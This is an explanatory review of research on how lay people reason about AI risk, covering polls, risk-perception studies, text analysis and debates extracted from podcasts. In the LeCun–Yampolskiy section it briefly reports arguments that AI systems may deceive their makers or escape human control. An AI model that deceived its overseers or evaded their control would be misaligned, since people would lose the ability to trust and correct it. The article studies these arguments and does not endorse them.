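# How the public reasons about AI risk: evidence from large-scale text analysis, surveys and experiments

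## Public concern about AI and how researchers study the reasons behind it

Lay reasoning about AI risk refers to the reasons, comparisons and rules of thumb that people without professional expertise in artificial intelligence (AI) use to judge its dangers. These dangers include immediate harms, which AI already causes or is about to cause, such as job loss, bias, misinformation and harm to children. They also include existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control. Psychologists, political scientists, communication scholars and computer scientists study this reasoning through polls, interviews, experiments and automated analysis of large bodies of text.

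Most of the figures that reach the press come from polls, which record people's opinions but little about how they formed them. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from studies between 2014 and 2023. The vast majority of the questions were about what people know and believe, and few were about what they feel or do. Someone who ticks "very concerned" may be thinking of a film, a news story or a carefully worked-out argument, and the answer doesn't show which.

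### Opinion in autumn 2026

In September 2026, while the heads of leading AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown, several pollsters asked Americans about the most serious dangers of AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% had little or no concern.

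The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

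Some of this concern may be a reaction to the month's news. But Quinnipiac also asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the share who answered "more harm", 53%, had hardly changed since March. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern has risen since 2023 among liberals but stayed flat among conservatives.

### How wording and answer options move the figures

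The same polls give different estimates of how many Americans want AI development to stop. Politico's poll offered two positions, and 48% chose a pause, on the ground that AI is already "good enough", while 31% chose carrying on. Quinnipiac's poll offered four positions, including "slow down", which 47% chose. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

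Where an analyst sets the cutoff matters as much. In the Politico poll, 17% of respondents think it nearly certain that AI will destroy humanity. Adding those who see a significant risk brings the share to 37%, and adding those who see a moderate risk brings it to 63%. Landymore's headline calls all 63% "terrified", though about two in five of them chose "moderate". The published figures combine "very small" and "none", so they don't show how many people rule the danger out.

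Concern is also a different thing from expectation. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred can sensibly be very concerned about it, much as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. So Quinnipiac's 73% says little about how likely people think the event is. When pollsters do ask about likelihood, the words for the event seem to matter a good deal. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a 2025 survey in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI "will destroy humanity". In a poll of registered voters in mid-2026, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27% thought human extinction because of AI likely. The samples differ, and so do the dates, but the later poll gave the lower number. One plausible explanation is that "destroy humanity" leaves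 room for social or moral ruin, which "extinction" does not. (The format in which people state a probability moves it as well.)

Results also change when a survey offers a middle answer. In Gallup (2026), 52% of respondents said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 39% said it does more harm. That leaves at most 9% who said it does more good, compared with 34% in the Quinnipiac poll, which reported no middle answer. The two questions don't match exactly, because Quinnipiac asked specifically about daily life. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the optimism in two-way questions is mild, and that optimists are more likely than pessimists to choose a middle answer when one is offered.

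Offering "not sure" seems to have a similar effect on questions about pace. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that offered "not sure", which 16% chose. The "too quickly" share was almost identical at 63%, while 19% said "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly".

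Poll results also depend on whether people are asked about one danger or asked to compare two. When CBS asks about AI acting on its own to harm people, most say they are worried. But when Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose their greater concern, only 33% named autonomous AI agents, while 52% named humans using AI to do harm. Similarly, *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that voters lean towards economic disruption as the greater concern when the alternative is AI falling out of human control. These findings are consistent because people can worry about both dangers and still rank one higher when they have to choose.

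The clearest evidence that question wording affects answers comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. When the choice was between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, 38% did. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings of the question. Advocates and opponents could each cite the figure that suits them best, but the more reliable finding is that a majority supported oversight under every wording.

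Agree-or-disagree items have their own weakness, because some people agree with any statement they are given. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 69.5% expected AI to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones. If the same people answered both items, at least 21% must have agreed with both. Holding both views is coherent, but quoting either percentage alone misrepresents many of the people included in it.

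Survey respondents may picture different things when asked about AI. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked for the first type of AI that comes to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and 7% images and videos. A question about whether AI threatens humanity means something different to someone thinking of a homework helper than to someone thinking of a killer robot.

### Concern and salience

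Salience is how highly a person ranks an issue among everything they care about, as distinct from what they think of it when asked. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, only about 2% did both. Most of the 6% who named AI therefore had some other reason for doing so.

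The gap also appears when pollsters ask open-ended questions. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, which reported voters' reactions to AI in their own words, 5% mentioned threats to jobs, 10% said that they were afraid or that AI is dangerous, and 1% voiced fears out of science fiction. People believe, or at least agree, that AI will reduce jobs, but this isn't the first thing AI brings to mind.

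Jain thinks AI ranks low because the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and suggests that opinion could then change quickly. That may be right, but the data don't show that people "don't care", as the headline claims. It is hard for any issue to reach the top two when it competes with the economy. People might also leave AI off the list because they expect the catastrophe in fifty years, or because they think no politician can prevent it. When AP-NORC asked about the issue by itself, about eight in ten adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. To find out why the same public ranks AI so low, researchers have to look at people's reasons.

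### Heuristics, frames and arguments

Three concepts do most of the work in research on those reasons, and a single invented remark can illustrate them all:

> "My phone's assistant can't even set a timer properly, so I'm not losing sleep over robots taking over."

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a hard question with an easier one. Here, the speaker uses how well their phone works today to judge what AI systems will be able to do in ten or twenty years and whether people will be able to control them. Heuristics are often useful, and this one would work well for a technology that changes slowly.

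A frame is a way of presenting or interpreting an issue that emphasizes some aspects of it over others. For example, the phrase "robots taking over" presents the danger of AI as a revolt of machines with bodies. It leaves out people who use AI to do harm and the gradual handover of decisions to software. The speaker may have picked up the frame from a film or a headline without choosing it.

An argument consists of a conclusion and the premises, stated or assumed, that are meant to support it. The remark's one stated premise is that the assistant fails at a simple task, and its conclusion is that a takeover is not worth worrying about. To get from one to the other, the speaker must also assume something like "a technology that fails at simple tasks today will not become dangerous in any period I need to worry about". An argument with at least one unstated premise, like this one and most everyday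 arguments, is called an enthymeme.

Frames, stated premises and heuristics require different evidence. An analyst can count frames and stated premises in a transcript, but has to infer a heuristic because it is a mental process. The analyst can't tell from the transcript whether the speaker judged future AI by the phone, or was already unworried and mentioned the phone only when asked why. An experiment could help distinguish the two. If the speaker relied on the heuristic, seeing a demonstration of a far more capable assistant should make them more worried.

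### The psychometric approach

Psychologists were studying lay judgements of danger long before AI was a public issue. The psychometric approach, which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues introduced in 1978, starts from the observation that people treat risk as more than a body count. Respondents rate a range of hazards, such as nuclear power, handguns and X-rays, on a list of qualities: whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether it is new, whether it could kill many at once, whether science understands it, and so on. The researchers then calculate which qualities rise and fall together across the hazards. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that would account for those correlations. With two dimensions, the model for each rating is roughly

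rating = a × dread + b × unfamiliarity + error,

where every hazard has its own scores for dread and unfamiliarity, and every quality has its own weights a and b.

Studies of risk perception have repeatedly found two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scores high on dread when people see it as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and likely to kill, and high on unfamiliarity when they see it as new, poorly understood by science and slow to show its effects. In Slovic's work, nuclear power scored high on both, and the more dread a hazard evoked, the more strictly people wanted government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths more closely than the public's did.

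An AI system that escapes human control would seem to score high on both dimensions almost by definition. Everyday familiarity with AI products, however, does little to calm people. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans, and 48% of daily users, describe themselves as worried about AI. People can apparently know a chatbot well and still find its long-term consequences unclear.

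Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, applied a simplified version of the approach to AI. They recruited 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. Each participant rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, for likelihood within ten years, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. The scenarios ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The average ratings, on a scale from −100% to +100%, were as follows.

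| Rating | AI academics | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2% | 12.7% |
| Risk | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Benefit | 15.3% | −5.2% |
| Overall value | −4.0% | −19.7% |

The academics expected more of the scenarios to come true than the public did, and saw less risk and more benefit in them. But they also thought it more likely that AI will favour certain groups of people. The public thought it more likely that "AI will destroy humanity" and that "AI can no longer be controlled by humans".

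Brauner and colleagues also estimated how each group weighs risk against benefit in reaching an overall judgement:

- Public: value = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit
- Academics: value = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

Benefit counts for about twice as much as risk in the public's judgments of AI and about three times as much in the academics', a difference the paper stresses. On these numbers, though, the public's verdict is harsher because the two groups disagree about how risky and how useful AI will be, and hardly at all because they weigh risk against benefit differently. Putting the public's average ratings into the academics' equation gives a value of about −20%, almost the same as the public's own figure, because the academics' equation gives risk less weight but also starts from a lower value.

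People who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, and this correlation was much stronger among the public (−0.64) than among the academics (−0.30). In principle, a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous. One would expect a strong negative correlation if many people used a heuristic, answering both questions from their general liking or dislike of AI, but a correlation can't prove that they do.

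Some of the gap between the academics and the public may have little to do with expertise. The study recruited the academics through personal networks and email invitations to about 450 researchers. The 119 academics were younger than the public sample (a median age of 36.5 against 51), and 93 of them were men. Participants also did not rate dread or unfamiliarity directly, so the study shows where the two groups disagree but not the reasons for their ratings.

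### What each kind of evidence is good for

Studying the reasons themselves requires other methods, each of which observes a different group of people. A topic model is a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together across many documents. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different texts so that they can attribute differences in the answers to the texts. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of citizens before and after the citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. Public consultations usually rely on a self-selected sample, meaning people who chose to take part and so may differ from the population as a whole.

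| Evidence | Whose reasoning it captures | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|
| Polls with fixed answers | A cross-section of the public | How many people accept a given statement, and is that number changing? |
| Topic models and other analysis of news and social media | Journalists and people who post | Which topics and frames are in circulation? |
| Premises from recorded debates | Debaters, often experts or advocates | What do speakers offer in support of their conclusions? |
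| Open-ended surveys and interviews | Whoever the researchers recruit, sometimes users of a single product | What reasons do people give when nobody supplies the options? |
| Survey experiments, including message tests | Respondents who have just read a short text | Does this text change people's answers? |
| Public consultations | A self-selected sample | What do the people who care enough to respond want? |
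| Deliberative polls | Citizens with time, information and company | What would people think after a proper discussion? |

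## Topics and frames in news and social media

Computer analysis of published text avoids one weakness of polls, because the writers choose their own words and subjects. But it covers only people who publish, and most people publish little or nothing about AI.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined newspaper articles, social media posts and interviews. They collected 371,312 English-language articles published from January 2018 to June 2024 in newspapers such as *The New York Times*, *China Daily* and *The Times of India*. They also collected 1,391,195 posts from verified accounts on Twitter (now X), from January 2018 to 20 April 2023. For most of that period, Twitter verified mainly public figures, journalists and organisations. The 57 interviews were with 44 people who work in AI, 13 of whom took part in both 2021 and 2023. The study covers what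 the public could read and how professionals talk, but it has no sample of lay people.

The researchers kept any document that contained at least one of 47 search terms. These included "artificial intelligence", "robot", "big data" and "self-driving car", so one of the resulting Twitter topics is about robot vacuum cleaners. From each article they analysed only the sentences close to a search term, about 84 words on average.

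### How discourse atoms turn words into topics

A conventional topic model treats each document as a "bag of words", recording which words it contains but not their order, so "AI will replace workers" and "workers will replace AI" look identical. According to Anthis and colleagues, such models typically produce only ten to twenty coherent topics.

The method they used instead, called discourse atoms, starts from words. An algorithm first gives every word a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. It adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar surroundings have similar vectors. "Layoffs" and "redundancies" should end up with similar vectors even if no article uses both.

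Next, the algorithm searches for a much smaller set of vectors, the atoms, from which it can approximately rebuild the vector of every word:

word vector ≈ c₁ × atom₁ + c₂ × atom₂ + … + cₖ × atomₖ

Most of the weights c are zero, so each word is built from only a few atoms. An ambiguous word like "agent" can belong partly to a topic about software and partly to one about selling houses, whereas ordinary clustering would put each word in exactly one group.

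Atoms and words occupy the same mathematical space, so the researchers can name each atom by looking at the words nearest to it. They named one Twitter atom "Existential Risk" because its nearest words included "take_over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe_out". The method can usually produce 100 or 200 topics before they stop making sense. To follow a topic over time, the researchers measured how often up to 50 of the words closest to it appeared. They published trends for 36 Twitter topics, chosen for their general interest.

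Topic names can mislead. Anthis and colleagues called one news topic "X-risk Campaigns", where "x-risk" means existential risk. Its nearest words include "doomsday", but also "autonomous_weapons" and "campaign_to_stop", which is probably a fragment of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That campaign opposes weapons that select targets without a human decision, which is a different issue from human extinction. A measure of press interest in extinction based on this topic would therefore include some coverage of arms control.

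Word vectors also can't distinguish belief from mockery. A post that warns of a robot takeover and one that mocks the warning use much the same words, so both raise the count. For the same reason, the method identifies topics more reliably than frames. Anthis and colleagues call their topics "atomic frames", but a topic such as GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) frames AI only when a writer connects it with something else. In their example, an entrepreneur might connect GPUs with a new industrial revolution, while a critic might connect them with fear of uncontrolled AI.

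### Three debates about AI

Anthis and colleagues identified three debates by reading the topics alongside the interviews. The evidence they quote for these debates comes from the AI professionals.

**How AI is made.** Some participants wanted developers to build expert knowledge and an understanding of cause and effect into AI. Others expected progress to come from systems that learn from ever more data, using ever more computing power, whether or not they welcomed it. One data scientist complained that models had failed during the Covid-19 pandemic because they relied on correlations that no longer held. Critics of the learning approach associate it with the risks of bias today and loss of control later.

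Participants placed AI between an ordinary tool and a humanlike coworker or companion, and many were uneasy about where to place it. The same data scientist said of a chatbot, "I love it, but it scares me at the same time." A software engineer dismissed talk of AI coworkers as mostly marketing. Earlier researchers had treated the user's independence and the machine's as two scales, but participants mostly spoke as if there were only one. A single scale has no obvious place for a system that acts independently without resembling a person, and some of the more serious warnings about AI concern such systems.

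Participants who discussed the ethics of AI tended to emphasize either its benefits or its risks, seldom both. This fits the negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit that Brauner and colleagues measured, although it was weaker among academics than among the public. Some participants didn't engage with the question. One considered his ethics more or less "already covered", and another said words like "catastrophic" make him "switch off completely".

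Anthis and colleagues suspect that warnings can backfire as they spread. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may be shortened to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of slowing AI down, played a critical part in the decision to start the company. But they acknowledge that their study doesn't measure the effects of frames.

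It is unclear whether lay people argue about the same three things. The researchers found participants through the attendance lists of AI events on LinkedIn, and those who gave their details had worked in AI for nine years on average. Lay people seem least likely to debate how AI is made, since that requires some idea of how developers build these systems.

### Narratives in the news

*We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* (Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes four such narratives, which differ in which risks they present as serious.

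| Narrative | Existential risk | Immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Future systems could escape human control and, in strong versions, cause extinction | Not the focus |
| Effective accelerationist | Zero or close to it | Small beside the benefits of rapid development |
| Real, immediate societal risks | Speculative, and a distraction | Urgent: deepfake pornography, unequal access, environmental damage |
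| Balanced risks | Real | Real, and best tackled together with existential risk |

The "immediate risks" narrative is based on the premise that attention to one danger takes needed attention away from the other. The "balanced" narrative contradicts this premise. Anthis and colleagues agree with the "balanced" narrative on this point, and suggest that concern about one AI risk may even increase concern about others.

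Gilardi and colleagues propose the four narratives in a commentary article and call for empirical research into them. According to *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from the Hertie School, a co-author's university, they report that AI news surged in 2023 and that 46% of articles on generative AI were negative. But an article about deepfakes can be as negative as one about extinction, so the figure doesn't show which narrative was most common.

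Studies of news content suggest that immediate harms get more coverage than speculative ones. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined three leading American dailies and found a cautious tone, with more emphasis on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. Coverage of an AI tool was more positive when only its developers or sellers discussed it. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which compares several countries, likewise reports that socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) describes a change after the chatbot's release in the kinds of threat journalists associated with AI and the humanlike qualities they attributed to it.

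Findings from American newspapers don't necessarily hold in other countries or on social media. In the cross-country comparison, Israeli and Indian outlets gave socioeconomic and environmental risks a much smaller share of their coverage than American, British, South African and Australian outlets did. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* describes an overall move from concern to optimism after the launch of ChatGPT. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) used a language model to sort 152,485 social media posts about the technology's social impact. Of the posts about imagined futures shared by humans and AI, 33.8% were positive, the largest share for any topic, while posts about work and about regulation were mostly neutral.

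### Reddit and LessWrong

Posts on Reddit, a site made up of many discussion forums, show how people who are neither journalists nor public figures discuss AI. An exploratory analysis of 6,374 posts from 29 January to 1 March 2026 used an algorithm to group posts with similar meanings, and the analyst could interpret 23 of the groups. Their topics included job loss, regulation, AI-generated spam and whether machines can be persons, and the largest group held only about 10% of the posts. The most negative groups were about things already happening to people, such as losing work, sorting through AI-generated content or losing trust in a particular AI company.

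The topics partly reflect the analyst's choice of search terms. The 40 terms included "EU AI Act" and "AI replace jobs", so topics about European regulation and job loss were almost certain to appear. Software that scores emotional language may rate a calm argument that AI could cause human extinction as neutral, so the tone scores don't show that Reddit users find extinction less worrying than spam.

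Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, studied a narrower group. They collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, between 2023 and 2025, and used language models to help assign each post one main theme. Four themes about self-control, including dependency, relapse and ways of coping, made up about 39% of the classified posts. Misaligned or uncontrollable AI and existential risk together made up 12%. Judging by the published counts, these percentages cover about 1,185 posts, roughly half of those collected. Fear was concentrated in posts about control and technical risk.

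These shares are weak evidence of how common each worry is among chatbot users, let alone the public. One of the two forums exists for people who think they use chatbots too much, so dependency was bound to rank high. The study is more useful for showing that many of these writers see the risk of AI as being unable to stop talking to it, a danger that polls about jobs and extinction miss.

In sharp contrast, members of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, have debated existential risk from AI for more than a decade. In a 2023 survey of the community, the median respondent was 29 and more than half worked in computing. An analysis of 884 posts about AI risk from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release classified them as "abstract" (about future systems that pursue their own goals) or "tangible" (about the misuse of existing systems, for example to write malware). The share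 of tangible posts rose from 28.5% to 39.5% after the release. More conservative measures showed a smaller shift in the same direction.

The analysts classified each post by how closely it resembled 32 example sentences of each kind. The classifier matched the human coders' agreed verdict on 34 of 40 test posts. The coders often disagreed at first, because many posts mixed the two kinds, and most people who posted wrote about both. About three in five posts were still abstract after ChatGPT's release. A researcher who took LessWrong as a guide to public reasoning would expect long arguments about the goals of future machines, not Reddit's posts about spam and lost work.

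### Who writes the posts

In the summer of 2021, the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter produced 97% of all tweets by American adults, according to Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*. The median user in the other three-quarters posted no tweets a month. Only 14% of the most active users' posts were original tweets, and most of the rest were retweets and replies.

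The people on a platform also change, which makes trends hard to interpret. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) found that 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats used X, compared with 20% and 26% two years earlier. If worry about AI in posts on X rose or fell over those two years, the cause could be a change in who was posting, even if nobody changed their mind. Reddit's user base is skewed by education, with about four in ten college graduates using it, compared with 15% of adults who have no more than a high school diploma.

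*Spatiotemporal variations of public opinion on social distancing in the Netherlands* warns of a further bias, that Twitter is likely to over-represent extreme views, and adds that the software used to sort tweets by opinion makes errors. Surveys are a better guide to the balance of opinion. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys because online debate is so unrepresentative, and all five found more negative views of AI than positive ones.

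Social media text may be better at showing which beliefs go together than how common each belief is. *Comparing covariation among vaccine hesitancy and broader beliefs* checked Twitter data against a nationally representative American survey. The two differed greatly in how common each belief was, but agreed well on which beliefs the same people tended to hold, at least when the researchers judged a user's position by the links in their tweets. This is encouraging for research on AI, but it doesn't validate discourse atoms, which capture words used in similar contexts rather than beliefs held by the same person.

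The Twitter data that Anthis and colleagues used are also old. They span more than five years, but less than five months of that came after ChatGPT's release, so they describe a conversation in which few people had used a capable chatbot. They end about six weeks before the best-known warning about AI, a public statement in May 2023 in which hundreds of AI scientists and executives ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

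Newer and more representative text would still leave the reasons for people's beliefs unclear. If posts about AI and job loss doubled in a month, the cause could be a round of layoffs, a popular film, an organised campaign or a few very busy accounts. Researchers could not tell from the count whether the writers had lost jobs to AI or had only read a headline. They can identify reasons only where someone states a conclusion and supports it, so some researchers extract premises from recorded debates instead.

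## Premises extracted from recorded debates

Long interviews give people room to explain why they believe something, which headlines and posts rarely do. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast into premises and find where opposing arguments differ. The podcast's conversations last two to three hours and are often about AI. A revised version of the study, dated 29 September 2026, covers 1,943 conclusions about AI, and several of its findings differ from those of the first version.

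The speakers are podcast guests, mostly experts, so the study covers arguments the public hears rather than lay reasoning. In the first version, academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of the guests who discussed AI risk. Guests from media and the arts took sides more often than academics did, especially the pessimistic side, while industry leaders leaned towards optimism. The odds that a conclusion was pessimistic were about 47% higher after ChatGPT's release, though this may be because Fridman invited different people. The study doesn't measure which of these arguments listeners notice, believe or repeat.

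### Five types of premise

Truong and colleagues sort every premise into one of five types. The examples below are invented, and the last column comes from the first version of the study.

| Type | Form | Example about jobs | How often speakers leave it unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | X counts as Y | "Checking an AI's work counts as a real job." | About half the time |
| Factual | X is or was the case | "Banks already use AI to answer customers." | Rarely |
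| Forecast | X will happen | "AI will do most office work by 2035." | In a minority of cases |
| Causal | X leads to Y | "Cheaper software creates demand for programmers." | About half the time |
| Evaluative | X is good or bad | "Losing your livelihood is bad." | More than 90% of the time |

Three operators join the premises into a chain. Combination (+) links premises that work together, implication (→) leads from premises to whatever they support, and evaluation (^) attaches a value judgement to a state or event. The earlier remark about the phone assistant would look like this:

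The argument "my assistant can't set a timer, so a takeover isn't worth worrying about" has one stated premise, which is factual. It also relies on an unstated forecast that a technology that fails at simple tasks today won't become dangerous any time soon.

An example of an evaluation is "AI could wipe out humanity, and that would be terrible." Evaluative premises often go unstated, probably because speakers see no need to say the second half aloud.

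In the revised analysis, 76% of the conclusions rest on at least one unstated premise, which makes the arguments for them enthymemes, compared with 96% in the first version. The drop probably reflects a change in procedure more than a change in how guests talk, because analysts have to decide which gaps in an argument are big enough to fill.

### How the models build a chain

In the first version, GPT-4.1 divided each transcript into segments of roughly ten to twenty minutes, each on a single theme. Two other models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separately summarized what the guest said about AI, and GPT-4.1 merged their summaries. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude then listed each conclusion with its premises, labelled the premises by type and drew the links between them. They also checked their work for missing premises and wrong labels. Finally, GPT-4.1 compared the two results and either picked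 the better one or combined them.

The models supply unstated premises by assuming that the speaker is trying to be coherent and inferring what else must be true for the conclusion to follow. They give each premise a confidence score from 0 to 100.

In the next stage, the models label each chain's conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral, and pair every optimistic chain with every pessimistic one on the same topic. For each pair, they assess whether the chains conflict and list the points of conflict. A conflict that doesn't depend on any earlier one is called a "root". In the revised version, two models still work separately and a third combines their results.

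### An example: LeCun and Yampolskiy

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy hold nearly opposite views on existential risk from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero. The first version of the podcast study sets out both men's chains of reasoning in full.

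LeCun concludes that a sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence wiping out humanity is an implausible scenario. His argument has 12 premises, four of them unstated. He argues that human-level AI will arrive gradually because it needs advances in memory, reasoning, planning and modelling the world. The models add the unstated premise that gradual progress leaves time to develop safety measures. LeCun also argues that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a desire to dominate, and that people can control an AI system's behaviour through design.

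LeCun also appeals to precedent: jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements, and he expects society to improve the guardrails on AI in the same way. The unstated premise is that AI safety will follow the pattern of other complex technologies. The scenarios he rejects assume that AI will emerge suddenly and, according to a premise added by the models, that it will have an inherent drive to dominate. He considers both assumptions false. His conclusion also depends on another unstated premise, that scenarios built on false assumptions are implausible.

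Yampolskiy concludes that superintelligent AI poses overwhelming and probably catastrophic risks that nobody can adequately control. His argument has 31 premises, seven of them unstated. In several of these, he argues that developers poorly understand the training process that produces modern AI, that current systems already behave in unintended ways, and that no test can rule out that a system is deceiving its makers. He also argues that aligning AI with everyone's values is intractable because people's values differ. One of the unstated premises is that safe AI would have to follow human values.

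Yampolskiy also argues that a pause in development would be necessary but isn't feasible, because companies and countries have strong incentives to continue. The models combine these arguments into an unstated causal premise that catastrophic risks are unavoidable. Five of the other unstated premises are evaluative, including one that the destruction of humanity is bad.

The two chains contradict each other most directly on three questions:

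| Question | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Can people control advanced AI? | Yes, through design | No, control is fundamentally impossible |
| What happens when something goes wrong? | Engineers improve the technology step by step | A single failure could be irreversible and fatal |
| Will safety work keep up? | Guardrails will improve as AI becomes more capable | Safety work lags far behind, and regulation has limited effect |

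The first version treats the question of control as the only root. The revised version identifies seven conflicts between the two men and treats three as roots, which seems more realistic. LeCun's comparison with jet engines depends on people surviving the early failures, so the second question could divide the two men even if they agreed that control is possible in principle.

Part of LeCun's chain doesn't engage with Yampolskiy's at all. LeCun attributes to his opponents the assumptions that superintelligence will emerge suddenly and will inherently want to dominate, but neither appears among Yampolskiy's premises. Someone who heard both interviews might think that LeCun had answered Yampolskiy, when he had answered a different argument. (Truong and colleagues describe the arguments without judging whether they are sound.)

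The example also shows that the labels can be debatable. The models classified both men's premises about control as factual, but Yampolskiy's, "Nobody can control a superintelligence", is about systems that don't exist yet and could just as well be classified as a forecast.

### Where opposing arguments conflict

The revised version compares three debates: existential risk, employment, and AI's effects on human relationships. It first finds that an optimist and a pessimist on the same topic often don't contradict each other. The figure for each type of premise is its average share of the root conflicts in a pair.

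| | Existential risk | Employment | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pairs that truly conflict | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Causal roots | 40.2% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast roots | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual roots | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative roots | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional roots | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

On employment, for instance, one guest may argue that retraining helps displaced workers adapt, while another argues that the profits from AI will go to a few companies, and they can both be right. In the first version, by contrast, the models found a conflict in 39 of 42 opposed pairs on employment. One possible reason is that the revised version assigns many conclusions to more than one topic (3,215 assignments for 1,943 conclusions), so more of its pairs match arguments that are only loosely related.

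Even on existential risk, "optimistic" can be a misleading label. One of the most common optimistic arguments, made by eight speakers, is that the danger comes from people misusing AI and not from AI acting on its own. These speakers warn about manipulation, surveillance and weapons, so a listener who agreed with them could truthfully tell a pollster that they were very worried about AI.

A type of premise could produce many conflicts simply because speakers use it a lot. Truong and colleagues therefore calculate how often each type would be a root if conflicts fell on premises at random. For N conflicting pairs,

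expected share of a type = (1/N) × Σ (premises of that type in both chains ÷ all premises in both chains)

On existential risk, the guests mostly disagree about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom dispute each other's facts. Factual premises account for 19.0% of the roots of disagreement, against an expected 38.6%. Forecasts account for 25.7%, against an expected 10.7%, and causal premises for 40.2%, against an expected 28.7%.

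Some of the first version's claims look weaker in the revised data. It reported no significant moral disagreement over existential risk or employment, with evaluative premises at the root of 1.2% of conflicts over existential risk and none over employment. Those shares are now 11.1% and 6.7%, which are still lower than chance would predict but not negligible. The first version also described optimists as making shorter arguments and relying more on forecasts. In the revised analysis, optimists don't differ significantly from neutral speakers in either respect, and pessimists use about half a premise more.

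### Why AI companionship raises questions of value and definition

Evaluative and definitional premises together account for 40% of the root conflicts about human relationships, compared with 15% for existential risk and 7% for employment. Much of this difference is due to the topics. People disagree about whether it is good for a lonely person to fall in love with a chatbot, but nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so debates about extinction are mostly about whether it will happen.

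In the podcasts, the most common optimistic argument, made by six speakers, was that AI companions relieve loneliness and isolation. Four speakers replied, in effect, that a machine can only simulate a relationship, because a real one requires things like consciousness or shared mortality. This dispute is about what counts as a relationship, so measuring users' moods wouldn't settle it. Both sides could agree, for example, that a widower who talks to an AI companion every evening feels less lonely.

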